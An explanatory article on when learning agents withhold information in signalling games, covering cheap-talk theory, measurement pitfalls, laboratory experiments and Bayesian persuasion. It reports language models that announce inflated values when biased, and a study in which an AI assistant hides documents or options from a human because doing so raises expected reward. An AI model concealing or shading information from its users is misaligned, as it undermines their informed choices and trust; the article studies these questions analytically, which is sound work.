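# When learning agents withhold information from their partners

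## What does it mean for a trained agent to withhold information?

Studies of communication between agents often start with a sender, who has some information, and a receiver, who must act on only as much of it as the sender passes on. Economists use this arrangement to study advice and bargaining, philosophers to study how arbitrary signs acquire meanings, and computer scientists to train programs that coordinate with one another. A sender withholds information when its messages carry less relevant information than it has and could convey. People do this for reasons such as protecting a bargaining position. A program's behaviour results from training or selection, so its reasons may not resemble human ones, and even establishing that it withholds information takes some care.

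### The setting, and how agents learn in it

The philosopher David Lewis analysed signalling games of this kind in 1969, and *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (Freeborn, 2025) defines them as follows. The sender knows the state, which is drawn at random from a list with fixed probabilities. The sender's rule assigns a probability to each message for each state, and the receiver's rule assigns a probability to each act for each message. A payoff function determines what the players earn for every combination of state and act. The messages have no meaning at the outset. If sending a message also has no direct effect on payoffs, binds nobody and cannot be checked, economists call it cheap talk.

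Suppose a reservoir's water level is 1, 2, 3 or 4, each with probability one quarter. The sender sees the level. The receiver does not, but has to set a sluice gate to one of four positions. Both earn 1 if the position matches the level and 0 otherwise. A receiver that guesses earns 0.25 on average, and one that learns the exact level earns 1.

Reinforcement learning is the usual way to train such players. Murphy (2024) sets out the standard account in *Reinforcement Learning*. An agent chooses its actions by a policy, a rule that maps what it has observed to what it does. A reward function scores the results, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. Freeborn illustrates the simplest version with urns. The sender has one urn for each state, filled with balls labelled with messages. The receiver has one urn for each message, filled with balls labelled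 with acts. Each player draws a ball at random from the relevant urn and sends the message or performs the act on its label. After a rewarded round, each adds another ball of the kind it drew, which makes the same choice more likely next time. Neural networks have adjustable weights instead of urns, but Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) explain in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* that a common training rule called REINFORCE works similarly, strengthening actions that brought reward and weakening the rest.

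A sender that learns by this procedure can stop informing its partner without representing what the receiver believes or intending to mislead it. Suppose the sender at the reservoir instead earns 1 whenever the gate is at position 4, whatever the level, and the receiver starts out trusting the messages. At level 1, drawing a "4" ball leads to position 4 and adds another "4" ball to the urn, while drawing a "1" ball leads to position 1 and adds nothing. All four of the sender's urns gradually fill with "4" balls, until the sender transmits the same message in every state, which game theorists call pooling. The message then carries no information about the level, so a receiver rewarded for matching the level does better to ignore it.

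Agents can fail to communicate even when both would gain from it. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that cheap talk affects the sender's reward only through the receiver's behaviour. If the receiver acts the same way whatever the message, every message earns the sender the same average reward, so training doesn't favour one over another. If the messages are random, the receiver gains nothing by paying attention to them. This outcome, called babbling, is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing only its own behaviour. Garrido-Merchán therefore treats a training run that ends with an unused channel as having converged correctly, though to the worse of the available outcomes.

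In very small games chance can break the deadlock, because a few lucky early rounds tilt the urns towards a code. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, explain why luck often fails to do so in other games. If level 4 occurs 40 per cent of the time and the other levels 20 per cent each, the receiver's best policy without messages is always to set the gate to 4. Suppose the sender then begins to favour one symbol slightly at level 1, so that receiving it raises the chance of level 1 from 20 to 25 per cent. Level 4 is still the best guess, so the receiver should go on ignoring the symbol, and the sender gains nothing from its new habit. Training methods that reward randomness to encourage exploration make matters worse, because they push the sender back towards choosing symbols at random.

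### Withholding and its neighbours

Entropy measures a receiver's uncertainty in bits. It is the sum of −p log₂ p over the possible states, where p is the probability of each. Four equally likely states give 2 bits, the equivalent of two yes-or-no questions. Mutual information, the standard measure of how much a message conveys, is the average number of bits by which the message reduces this uncertainty. Dividing it by the initial entropy gives normalised mutual information, the share of the uncertainty removed, from 0 to 1. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) uses this scale for language models, with babbling at 0 and full revelation at 1.

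With all four levels equally likely again, the sender at the reservoir might follow any of these rules:

| Sender's rule | Messages at levels 1, 2, 3, 4 | Bits conveyed | Normalised mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full report | "1", "2", "3", "4" | 2 | 1 |
| Naming the half | "low", "low", "high", "high" | 1 | 0.5 |
| Babbling | a random symbol at every level | 0 | 0 |
| Lying at level 3 | "1", "2", "4", "4" | 1.5 | 0.75 |
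| Constant exaggeration | "2", "3", "4", "5" | 2 | 1 |

Naming only the half is the simplest form of withholding. Every message is true, but after "low" the receiver still faces two equally likely levels, so the message has removed only 1 of the original 2 bits of uncertainty. Whether the sender is withholding depends on what it could have sent and on what matters to the receiver. A sender with only two symbols can convey at most 1 bit. If the gate had only two positions, one for low water and one for high, the missing bit would not affect the receiver's choice.

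Lying differs from withholding because it depends on the accepted meaning of a message, not on how much information the message carries. The sender in the table's fourth row says "4" at level 3, which is false, and a trusting receiver then opens the gate too far. A receiver that has learned the rule reads "4" as "3 or 4", so for that receiver the lie only withholds some information. Half of the time, 1 bit of uncertainty remains, so the average loss is half a bit. A sender that reported the levels in reverse, with "4" for 1, "3" for 2 and so on, would always send a false message but would still convey both bits to any receiver that knew the rule.

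Constant exaggeration works the same way. If a sender always adds 1 to the true level, the receiver can recover it by subtracting 1 from each message. Hasani Balyani and colleagues found that language models with a stated interest in a higher action tend to announce the true value plus a fixed amount. Such a sender is inaccurate, perhaps dishonest, but it withholds nothing from a receiver that can undo the shift. The measure therefore assumes a well-informed receiver, and messages with a high score can still mislead a naive one.

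### Why measurement is hard

The figures in the table are easy to compute because the rules are given. A researcher who studies trained agents has to work out the code from a log of states, messages and actions. If the researcher decodes the messages wrongly, an agent can seem to withhold information that it actually sent. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues tried a decoder that could not recover the value of a written number, messages that revealed nearly everything looked like near-babbling. Agents can also convey information without using the content of their messages. Lazaridou and Baroni describe agents that informed each other through the number of turns they took before ending a game, whatever symbols they exchanged, which a study of the symbols alone would have missed.

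A further difficulty is that communication needs two participants. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling, where an agent's messages depend statistically on what it has observed or is about to do, from positive listening, where messages change how the other agent behaves. It seems natural to assume that signalling implies listening, since an agent would be unlikely to learn to signal to a partner that ignored it.

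Lowe and colleagues showed that the assumption fails. They trained pairs of neural networks on games in which each player picks one of two, four or eight actions and a table gives the payoffs. Both players saw the payoff tables, which changed at random every round, and exchanged symbols before acting. The symbols predicted the sender's next action. In the smallest game, the mutual information between the two was about 0.20, well above the level for random messages, so the agents were communicating by the measures then in common use.

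The team then substituted one message for another and measured how the partner's action probabilities changed. The substitution made practically no difference in 89 per cent of the smallest games and 99.9 per cent of the largest. They also trained new pairs whose messages were replaced with random symbols before delivery, so that nothing the sender chose could reach its partner. The link between an agent's messages and its own actions was almost unchanged, at 0.198 compared with 0.202 without scrambling. This link arose because each agent used the same internal layers to choose its action and its message. Those layers sorted situations by the action they called for, so the messages followed the same pattern. When agents used separate networks for the two tasks, the figure fell to 0.028.

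The experiment does not show how often this happens when the sender has important information that the receiver lacks. Here both players could see the payoffs, and a separate network predicted an opponent's action about as well without the message as with it, so the receiver had little reason to use the message. The result still shows conclusively that a correlation between messages and the sender's behaviour does not establish that anyone has been informed.

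The same problem arises with language models. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models exchange strings of ten numbers before playing simple games of cooperation. The strings were far from random, and the most common numbers were often copies of values in the payoff table, which the partner already had. The team therefore tested whether the numbers affected what the receiver did. In single-round games, actions depended significantly on the numbers received in 21 of 60 testable combinations of model, game and assigned personality. With randomly generated numbers, this happened in none of 53 combinations, which is good evidence that receivers were responding to the models' messages. But numbers from models that had not been told to communicate influenced their partners about as often, in 23 of 57 combinations, so a receiver's reaction does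 not show that the sender was trying to communicate.

Two agents can coordinate every time without understanding each other. Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Successful Misunderstandings*, using agents that took turns as sender and receiver. There were two states, red and green, and two acts, opening and closing a switch. The sender never saw the act, the receiver never saw the state, and neither knew in advance which act suited which state. After 10,000 rounds the pairs earned the full reward of 1.00, yet in about half of the 1,000 repetitions the two agents read the signals in opposite ways.

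Suppose that red calls for closing the switch. Agent A sends "x" for red, and B has learned to close on "x". When they swap roles, B sends "y" for red, and A has learned to close on "y". Every round succeeds, although A would open the switch if it received its own signal "x". Whichever agent sends, the message conveys the whole state, so normalised mutual information is 1 and neither agent is withholding information. When a third agent joined, however, average reward recovered only to 0.80 after another 10,000 rounds, because some pairs read the signals in opposite ways. Groups of three in which all the agents interacted from the beginning almost always settled on a common reading. What a sender "could convey" therefore depends on the receiver. A code that is complete for an old partner may be useless to a newcomer, who might reasonably suspect the sender of withholding information.

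### Three causes of missing information

Where information really is missing, conflicting incentives may be the reason. The sender would earn less if the receiver knew more, as at the reservoir when the sender profits from an open gate. The sender's bias is the distance between the action it wants and the action the receiver wants. Theory predicts that a sender with a moderate bias can still send coarse messages, which reveal only the interval that contains the state. The reinforcement learners that Condorelli and Furlan (2023) trained in *Cheap Talking Algorithms* did send less informative messages as the bias grew.

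A sender may also fail to inform its partner because it has no incentive either way. If it earns the same reward wherever the gate stands, it gains nothing by reporting or hiding the level, so training does not push its messages in either direction. The messages may be noise, or they may be informative by accident, like the symbols in the experiment by Lowe and colleagues, which picked up information from the shared layers.

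The remaining cause is lack of skill, which can affect even agents whose interests coincide perfectly. A sender may not have discovered that a channel exists. *Cheap Talk Discovery and Utilization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that agents have no immediate incentive to look for one, since they must first learn which of their actions can affect what another agent observes. The receiver may also lack skill. In one of Freeborn's simulations, two senders described a garment, one naming its type and the other its colour, together conveying 2 bits of information. When an unfamiliar word replaced "red", a receiver that had learned each pair of words as a single unit lost almost 1 bit on average. A receiver that had learned the words separately lost about half as much.

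Indifference and lack of skill are easy to confuse, because a sender whose partner ignores every message is, for the moment, indifferent between them. Researchers can distinguish the two by changing the training but not the task. Eccles and colleagues kept the task rewards the same and added training terms that favoured varied messages from the sender and responsiveness in the receiver. The agents then communicated more consistently and performed better, so they had failed to communicate before because a shared code was hard to start.

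## When does it pay an informed agent to say less?

The sender at the reservoir wanted the gate at position 4 whatever the water level, and its messages ended up carrying no information. Most conflicts of interest are milder. An adviser on commission may want a client to invest somewhat more than is good for the client, but not to go bankrupt. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much such a sender can credibly reveal. Their model is still the starting point for the theory of cheap talk.

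### Why precise reports break down

In the simplest version, the state θ is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The sender observes θ and sends a message, and the receiver then chooses an action a. The receiver loses (a − θ)² and the sender loses (a − θ − b)². The receiver therefore wants an action equal to the state, while the sender wants one that is higher by the bias b. Both players know b. To minimise its expected loss, the receiver chooses the average of the states that the message leaves possible. For example, if it learns only that θ lies between 0.2 and 0.4, it chooses 0.3.

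Suppose b is 0.12 and the receiver believes every report. At a state of 0.40, an honest sender gets an action of 0.40 and loses 0.12², or 0.0144. If it reports 0.52 instead, it gets the action it wants and loses nothing. A receiver who expects this will subtract 0.12 from each report, but the sender then does better by adding 0.24. Constant exaggeration, which Hasani Balyani and colleagues found in language models, is therefore unstable.

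A biased sender can still be fully honest if the states are far enough apart. In *Lecture 4*, Wolitzky (2024) gives an example with four states, 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and a bias of 3/16. At state 0 the sender wants an action of 3/16, which is closer to 1/4 than to 0, so it claims the state is 1/4. If the bias were below 1/8, even the smallest lie would leave the action further from the one the sender wants than the truth would, so the sender would do best to be honest. When the states are closer together, a smaller bias is enough to prevent full honesty. An experiment with only a few states can therefore produce fully honest messages despite a conflict of interest.

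### The partition

With a continuous state, the sender can always shade a precise report slightly, but it can't make such a small change to a coarse message. Suppose the receiver answers one message with a low action and another with a high action. The sender picks the message whose action is closer to θ + b. If it prefers the high action at some state, it also prefers it at every higher state, so the states that share a message form an unbroken interval. Crawford and Sobel showed that every equilibrium of their model has this form, called a partition equilibrium. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in the original proof that such equilibria exist, though the theorem itself was correct.

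The lengths of the intervals follow from the sender's choice at a boundary. Let t be the boundary between an interval of length ℓ and the next one up, of length m. The receiver responds with the midpoints, t − ℓ/2 and t + m/2. A sender at t wants t + b, and it must be indifferent between the two actions. If it strictly preferred one of them, so would senders just across the boundary, and they would switch messages. The two distances must therefore be equal:

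b + ℓ/2 = m/2 − b, which gives m = ℓ + 4b.

Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. A sender with an upward bias can be fairly precise about low states, because it has little reason to understate, but its claims about high states have to be vague.

If there are N intervals and the first has length ℓ₁, the lengths add up to Nℓ₁ + 2bN(N − 1), which must equal 1. Since ℓ₁ has to be positive, N intervals are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. The largest possible number is

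N(b) = ⌈−1/2 + (1/2)√(1 + 2/b)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

For b = 0.12, two intervals are possible because 2 × 0.12 × 2 × 1 is 0.48, which is below the limit of 1. Three are not, because 2 × 0.12 × 3 × 2 is 1.44. The first interval has length (1 − 0.48)/2 = 0.26 and the second has length 0.74. The sender reveals only whether the state is in [0, 0.26] or [0.26, 1], and the receiver responds with 0.13 or 0.63. At the boundary state of 0.26, the sender wants 0.38, which is 0.25 from both actions. It prefers the low action in states below the boundary, such as 0.20, where it wants 0.32, and the high action in states above it, such as 0.30, where it wants 0.42. The sender never gains by switching messages, so the receiver can believe them.

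Hasani Balyani and colleagues computed the partitions for four values of the bias. They also computed each partition's normalised mutual information, with the state sorted into 20 equal bins. The receiver's expected loss is the sum of the cubed interval lengths divided by 12. If the receiver had no information, the loss would be 1/12, or about 0.0833.

| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Interval lengths | Receiver's expected loss | Normalised mutual information |
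|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | from 0.023 up to 0.263, in steps of 0.04 | 0.0033 | 0.53 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.010, 0.170, 0.330, 0.490 | 0.0132 | 0.33 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013, 0.333, 0.653 | 0.0263 | 0.22 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.260, 0.740 | 0.0352 | 0.18 |

Even a bias of 0.01, a hundredth of the range, removes almost half of the information on this measure. The receiver's loss rises much more slowly, because the receiver can still use the messages to avoid large mistakes. The number of intervals can also be misleading. At b = 0.04, for example, the lowest of the four intervals covers 1 per cent of the states, and the equilibrium with three intervals would raise the receiver's loss only from 0.0132 to 0.0135.

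The sender is worse off because it lacks credibility. Its expected loss is always the receiver's plus b², so at b = 0.12 it loses 0.0496 in the two-interval equilibrium. It would lose only 0.0144 if it told the whole truth and the receiver believed it. Before it learns the state, the sender would prefer to be honest and trusted, but once it knows the state it is tempted to exaggerate. It would therefore benefit from being able to commit to honesty in advance.

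### When there is nothing to say

Two intervals require 4b to be less than 1, so only babbling remains once the bias b reaches 0.25. To see why, suppose the first interval shrinks until it contains almost nothing but state 0. The receiver then answers the low message with an action near 0 and the high message with one near 0.5. A sender at state 0 has the most reason to send the low message, but if the bias is above 0.25, it prefers the action near 0.5 and sends the high message instead.

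As in any cheap-talk game, babbling is also an equilibrium at every smaller bias, with the receiver choosing 0.5 whatever it hears. An equilibrium is therefore always easy to find, but it may not be useful. In *Algorithmic Cheap Talk*, Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2024) proved that in games with finitely many states and actions and arbitrary payoffs, deciding whether any equilibrium gives the receiver more than babbling is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. The simple formula for N(b) depends on the special structure of the Crawford–Sobel model.

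When one player's gain is always the other's loss, communication helps neither player, and in any equilibrium both get exactly what they would get from babbling. The receiver can secure its babbling payoff by ignoring the messages, and the sender can hold it to that payoff by choosing messages without regard to the state. A similar problem arises when the sender wants a higher action in every state, even though that game isn't strictly zero-sum. If two messages led to different actions, the sender would always send the one that led to the higher action.

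An informed agent whose interests conflict with its partner's on one question can still communicate credibly about another. Wolitzky describes an example by the economists Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two products and a buyer will take at most one. The seller wants a sale and doesn't care which product it sells. The buyer's value for each product is a random number between 0 and 1, which the seller knows and the buyer doesn't. The buyer compares the expected value of a purchase with an outside option, also random between 0 and 1. Without communication, the buyer expects either product to be worth 1/2 and buys half the time. If the seller says which product is better, the buyer expects that one to be worth 2/3 and buys two-thirds of the time. The seller can credibly rank the products even though it can't credibly praise both. Wolitzky cautions that such communication may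 be fragile, because the seller earns the same from either sale and so a small private reason to favour one product could determine its recommendation instead.

### Choosing among equilibria

At b = 0.01 the model has seven equilibria, one for each number of intervals from one to seven. Sobel (2007) notes in *Cheap Talk* that, before the sender learns the state, both players expect to do better with more intervals. For this reason, applied researchers usually assume that the players will settle on the most informative equilibrium.

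In *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008) consider this argument weak, because the sender chooses its message after learning the state, and some senders then prefer babbling. At b = 0.12, a sender at state 0.38 wants an action of exactly 0.50, which babbling produces, while the two-interval equilibrium produces 0.63. The usual ways of eliminating implausible equilibria don't rule out babbling either. They rely on what a receiver should infer from an unexpected message, but because the choice of message doesn't directly affect payoffs, babbling senders can use every message at random, so none is unexpected.

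Chen and colleagues propose a different test, which an equilibrium passes if a sender at the lowest state would not gain by proving its state. A sender's claim to be at the lowest state is easy to believe, since everyone knows that it wants to seem higher. At b = 0.12, a sender at state 0 wants an action of 0.12. Babbling gives it 0.50, which is 0.38 too high, whereas proving its state would give it 0, which is only 0.12 too low, so babbling fails the test. The two-interval equilibrium passes because it gives the sender 0.13, which is only 0.01 too high. In the uniform case with squared losses, only the equilibrium with the most intervals ever passes.

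Chen and colleagues also derive this test from small departures from pure cheap talk, so it doesn't rest on intuition alone. They either penalize lying slightly or allow a small chance that the sender is simply honest and the receiver simply credulous. As these departures shrink to zero, all remaining equilibria pass the test, provided that the sender sends higher messages in higher states and the receiver responds to higher messages with higher actions.

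*Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) similarly assumes that the players share a ranking of the messages from low to high and always respect it. If they repeatedly adopt their best responses to each other, they converge on the most informative equilibrium. In that equilibrium, a sender with an upward bias uses only the highest messages, so exaggeration becomes part of the language. This is the most encouraging of these results for trained agents, but it doesn't cover agents that start with meaningless symbols, because they have no ranking to respect. Experiments are needed to find out whether reinforcement learners reach the same equilibrium anyway.

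### What people do in the laboratory

Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, tested the theory mainly on undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. The state was 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, and the receiver chose a whole number from 1 to 9. The sender's ideal action exceeded the receiver's by 0.5, 1.2, 2 or 4. No two people played each other more than once, so nobody could build a reputation with a particular partner. Correlations between states, messages and actions show how much information passed:

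| Gap between ideal actions | State and message: predicted | State and message: observed | State and action: predicted | State and action: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.21 |

The predictions are for the most informative equilibrium. Senders revealed less as the gap widened, as predicted, but at every gap except the smallest, they revealed more than any equilibrium allows. This is over-revelation, which economists call overcommunication. At gaps of 1.2 and 2, the receivers' actions still followed the state less closely than predicted, so the extra information in the messages didn't lead to better decisions.

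At the largest gap, receivers earned 65.8 points on average, less than the 71.6 they could have expected by ignoring every message and choosing 5. The messages did contain information. When senders said "5", for instance, the state averaged 3.25. But receivers didn't correct enough for the exaggeration, and senders earned 36.9 points instead of the predicted 29.5.

Cai and Wang attribute the pattern to differences in the participants' sophistication. Some senders always told the truth, and some receivers always believed what they heard. Slightly more sophisticated senders named the action they wanted, and slightly more sophisticated receivers subtracted the gap from what they heard. About three-quarters of the participants fitted one of these types or a more sophisticated one.

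*Cheap Talk Games* (Hsieh and Wang, 2016) found similar over-revelation among Taiwanese participants, so it isn't limited to one group of American students. It is less clear whether over-revelation lasts. Cai and Wang saw no clear trend over 31 rounds, but *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016) found that exaggeration grew over time and communication unravelled when two senders with private preferences competed. The two designs differ too much to show whether competition or hidden preferences caused the different results.

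### Saying less to a partner with the same goal

When its bias b is zero, the Crawford–Sobel sender can reveal everything, but it may choose not to if messages use up something both players value. Garrido-Merchán gives the examples of limited bandwidth, delay, and a turn the sender could have used for a physical action. Suppose each yes-or-no answer about the state lowers both players' payoffs by 0.01. One answer halves the range and reduces the expected loss from 0.0833 to 0.0208. A second reduces it to 0.0052, an improvement of 0.0156, which is still more than 0.01. A third would reduce it by only 0.0039, so the sender should stop after two. The best messages then divide the states into four equal intervals. A biased sender's intervals grow by 4b at each step, so the widths of the intervals can help distinguish a conflict of interest from a wish to be brief.

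*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies less obvious reasons to withhold information. In an assistance game, a human and an AI assistant receive the same reward, but only the human knows exactly what it depends on. In the paper's version, each may also see only part of the situation. The paper examines whether an assistant with exactly the human's goals would ever withhold information that it could give her without doing the task less well.

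In one example, a human must choose between two settings for a computer command. One setting is worth 0. The other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show her either the full manual, which lists the better setting and how much better it is, or a short summary, which lists only the better setting. A perfect decision-maker would earn 4 on average with either document.

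This human makes more mistakes when the options are closer in value. Emmons and colleagues use a standard model of such errors, Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e raised to the power of its expected value. After reading the summary, she expects the better setting to be worth 4 and chooses it with probability e⁴/(e⁴ + 1), or about 98 per cent, for an average reward of 3.93. After reading the manual, she almost always chooses correctly when the better setting is worth 7, but only 73 per cent of the time when it is worth 1. Her average reward is then 3.86, so the assistant serves her slightly better by leaving out the size of the difference.

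The advantage is small and depends entirely on the model of human error. Emmons and colleagues suggest that a long manual is easier to misread, but their calculation does not include its length. The summary helps only because it keeps the human from learning that her choice sometimes matters little, which would lead her to choose carelessly. They did not test the prediction on people, and someone whose mistakes came from haste or misunderstanding might respond differently.

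An assistant may also hide one thing in order to communicate another. In a second example, the human asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics processors. Only the assistant knows which versions will work with her other software, and it can't send her a message. It can only remove entries from the list. Its best policy is to remove every incompatible version, so that she can safely install anything that remains. She then learns from the list which versions are both available and compatible, which is all she needs to know, although someone who saw only the shortened list would conclude that the assistant had withheld information. Whether the assistant is withholding therefore depends on its policy across all situations and can't be established from a single act of concealment.

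Emmons and colleagues prove that this reason for hiding disappears if the assistant can send free, unlimited messages that the human understands. At least one optimal pair of policies then has the assistant leave the human's observations alone. The same is true if the assistant has no private information. Both results assume that the human responds as well as possible, so they don't rule out the example with the manual. A free channel would not help a biased sender in the Crawford–Sobel model, because messages in that model are already free and unlimited.

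In practice, the assistant may have to weigh what it knows against what the human knows. Emmons and colleagues simulated a choice among five products, each with one quality visible to the human and another that the assistant could sometimes see. The assistant could communicate only by hiding products, which also kept the human from using what she could otherwise see about them. Hiding more products became worthwhile as the assistant's private knowledge grew. When it had none, every additional product it hid lowered the average reward. When the human chose almost at random, the assistant did best to hide four of the five products, in effect making the choice for her, even though it had private information about only two.

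## What changes when the agent can commit, prove its claims or be caught later?

The biased sender in the cheap-talk model would gain if it could commit to honesty before learning the state. Some senders can do this. Others can prove what they say, or expect their partners to discover the truth later and remember who told it. Each possibility changes how much a sender reveals, even if its goals stay the same.

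### One prosecutor under three sets of rules

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The judge minds both kinds of mistake equally, so she convicts if what she hears raises the probability of guilt to at least 50 per cent.

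Suppose first that the prosecutor knows the truth and can say anything. He wants a conviction in every case, so the judge has no reason to believe him. The judge's estimate stays at 0.3, and the prosecutor wins no convictions through cheap talk.

Now suppose the prosecutor always has evidence that proves whether the defendant is guilty. He can show it or withhold it, but he can't forge it. He shows proof of guilt whenever he has it, so the judge infers from his silence that the defendant is innocent. She convicts all the guilty defendants and no others, so his conviction rate is 0.3.

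With commitment he does better still. Before he knows anything about the case, he chooses an investigation, which means deciding what tests to run and which witnesses to call. The judge sees his choice, and the law makes him report the result in full. Let the investigation always report "guilty" for a guilty defendant, and report "guilty" with probability x for an innocent one. After a "guilty" report, the judge's estimate is

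0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x).

The prosecutor wants x to be as high as possible without pushing this estimate below 0.5. That requires 0.3 + 0.7x = 0.6, so x is 3/7, or about 0.43. Out of 100 defendants, the investigation then reports all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones as guilty. Half of these 60 reports are correct, so the judge is just willing to convict. She convicts all 60 even though she knows that 70 of the 100 defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to win convictions.

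| Rule | Conviction rate | Share of verdicts that are correct | Normalised mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | 0 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Evidence that can be hidden but not faked | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Commitment to an investigation | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.32 |

A message can carry a good deal of relevant information without improving the receiver's decisions. The committed prosecutor's reports remove about a third of the judge's uncertainty, but the judge's verdicts are no more accurate than if she acquitted everyone. She correctly convicts 30 guilty defendants and acquits 40 innocent ones, and acquitting everyone would also give 70 correct verdicts. After a "guilty" report, she estimates the probability of guilt at exactly 0.5, so she would be right just as often if she ignored the report and acquitted.

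### How a committed sender chooses what to reveal

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the receiver's rationality restricts a committed sender in only one way, called Bayes plausibility. Her belief may rise after one message and fall after another, but her new beliefs, weighted by how often each occurs, must average to the old one. The judge ends up with a belief of 0 in 40 per cent of cases and 0.5 in the other 60 per cent, which averages to his original belief of 0.3 (0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5). Conversely, any set of beliefs with the right average can be produced by some signal, so the sender can choose the beliefs first and work out the messages afterwards.

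Let μ be the judge's belief in guilt and v(μ) the prosecutor's payoff when she holds that belief, which is 0 below 0.5 and 1 from 0.5 upwards. A signal that leads to two different beliefs earns an expected payoff on the straight line between the corresponding points on the graph of v. The concave envelope V(μ), the lowest concave curve that never falls below v(μ), gives the best available payoff at each starting belief. For the prosecutor, V(μ) is 2μ up to a belief of 0.5 and 1 from there on. At a starting belief of 0.3, V is 0.6 and v is 0, so he gains 0.6 from persuasion. Commitment helps a sender exactly when V is above v at the starting belief.

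How much a sender should reveal depends on the shape of the graph of its payoff against the receiver's estimate. Suppose a product is worth 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the seller's revenue depends on the buyer's estimate of its worth. If revenue is the square of the estimate, the seller earns 1/2 on average by revealing the worth and 1/4 by staying silent. If revenue is the square root of the estimate, the seller still earns 1/2 on average by revealing the worth, but about 0.71 by staying silent. In general, a sender should reveal everything if the graph is convex and nothing if it is concave.

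The biased sender from the Crawford–Sobel model is in the convex case, so it would commit to complete honesty. The prosecutor's payoff is a step function, which is neither convex nor concave, so he commits to partial honesty. Commitment therefore guarantees only that the sender does at least as well as it would without commitment. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication between the same two parties can give the sender a higher payoff.

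A simpler test works for problems too large to draw. If the receiver chooses from a finite list of actions and strictly prefers one of them at the outset, persuasion helps whenever the sender could learn something it would want to share. The receiver can become slightly more pessimistic without changing her action, so the sender can balance occasional good news with bad news that does it no harm.

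All this depends on the sender being unable to change the rule or distort the result later. Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that this is realistic in some settings, such as a school's grading policy or a clinical trial whose design researchers must register before enrolling anyone. A trained agent may be committed without any law or contract. Garrido-Merchán lists frozen weights as a form of credible commitment, since a network that has stopped learning keeps applying the same rule. A receiver can then learn that rule from experience.

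During training, whether the sender can in effect commit depends on how the two agents learn. If the receiver adapts fully to each change in the sender's rule, and the sender's updates take that adaptation into account, the sender is in the position of the committed prosecutor. An ordinary learner treats its partner's current behaviour as fixed, so it drifts towards the cheap-talk outcome, as the sender at the reservoir did. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) uses the theory of persuasion to train language models.

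### Partial commitment, and what people do with it

*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2019) studies senders who can commit only in part. The sender announces a plan, but the plan determines the message only with probability ρ. Otherwise the sender learns the state and can secretly choose a different message. The receiver knows ρ but can't tell whether the message came from the plan or the later choice.

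Their formulas give two thresholds for the prosecutor. If he can say anything, he says "guilty" whenever he gets to choose again, so innocent defendants receive a "guilty" report at least 1 − ρ of the time. The judge tolerates a rate of at most 3/7, so she ignores him if ρ is below 4/7, and he wins nothing. If ρ is 4/7 or higher, he can plan enough honesty to make up for his later lies, and he wins the full 0.6. If he can only hide evidence, he uses a second chance to reveal guilt, and the judge learns everything unless ρ is at least 0.7. Commitment therefore makes a sender more informative if it can lie, but less informative if it can only hide evidence.

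Fréchette and colleagues tested these predictions on 384 students at New York University. An urn held one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earned $2 for guessing the colour of a ball drawn at random, and the sender earned $2 if the guess was red. Some senders could claim any colour, while others could only name the true colour or send a neutral message. The table shows the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess a perfectly rational receiver would have made, averaged over the last 10 of 25 rounds.

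| Degree of commitment ρ | Sender can lie: predicted | Sender can lie: observed | Sender can only hide: predicted | Sender can only hide: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Both sets of senders responded to commitment in the predicted direction. But with full commitment, the ban on lying should make no difference. A sender who can't lie can send the neutral message for every red ball and half of the blue ones, which persuades a rational receiver just as well as the word "red". Few participants used the neutral message this way. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of the gap to "commitment blindness", meaning that some senders acted as though they couldn't commit. Without commitment, a sender does best to reveal red balls if it can't lie and to say "red" every time if it can.

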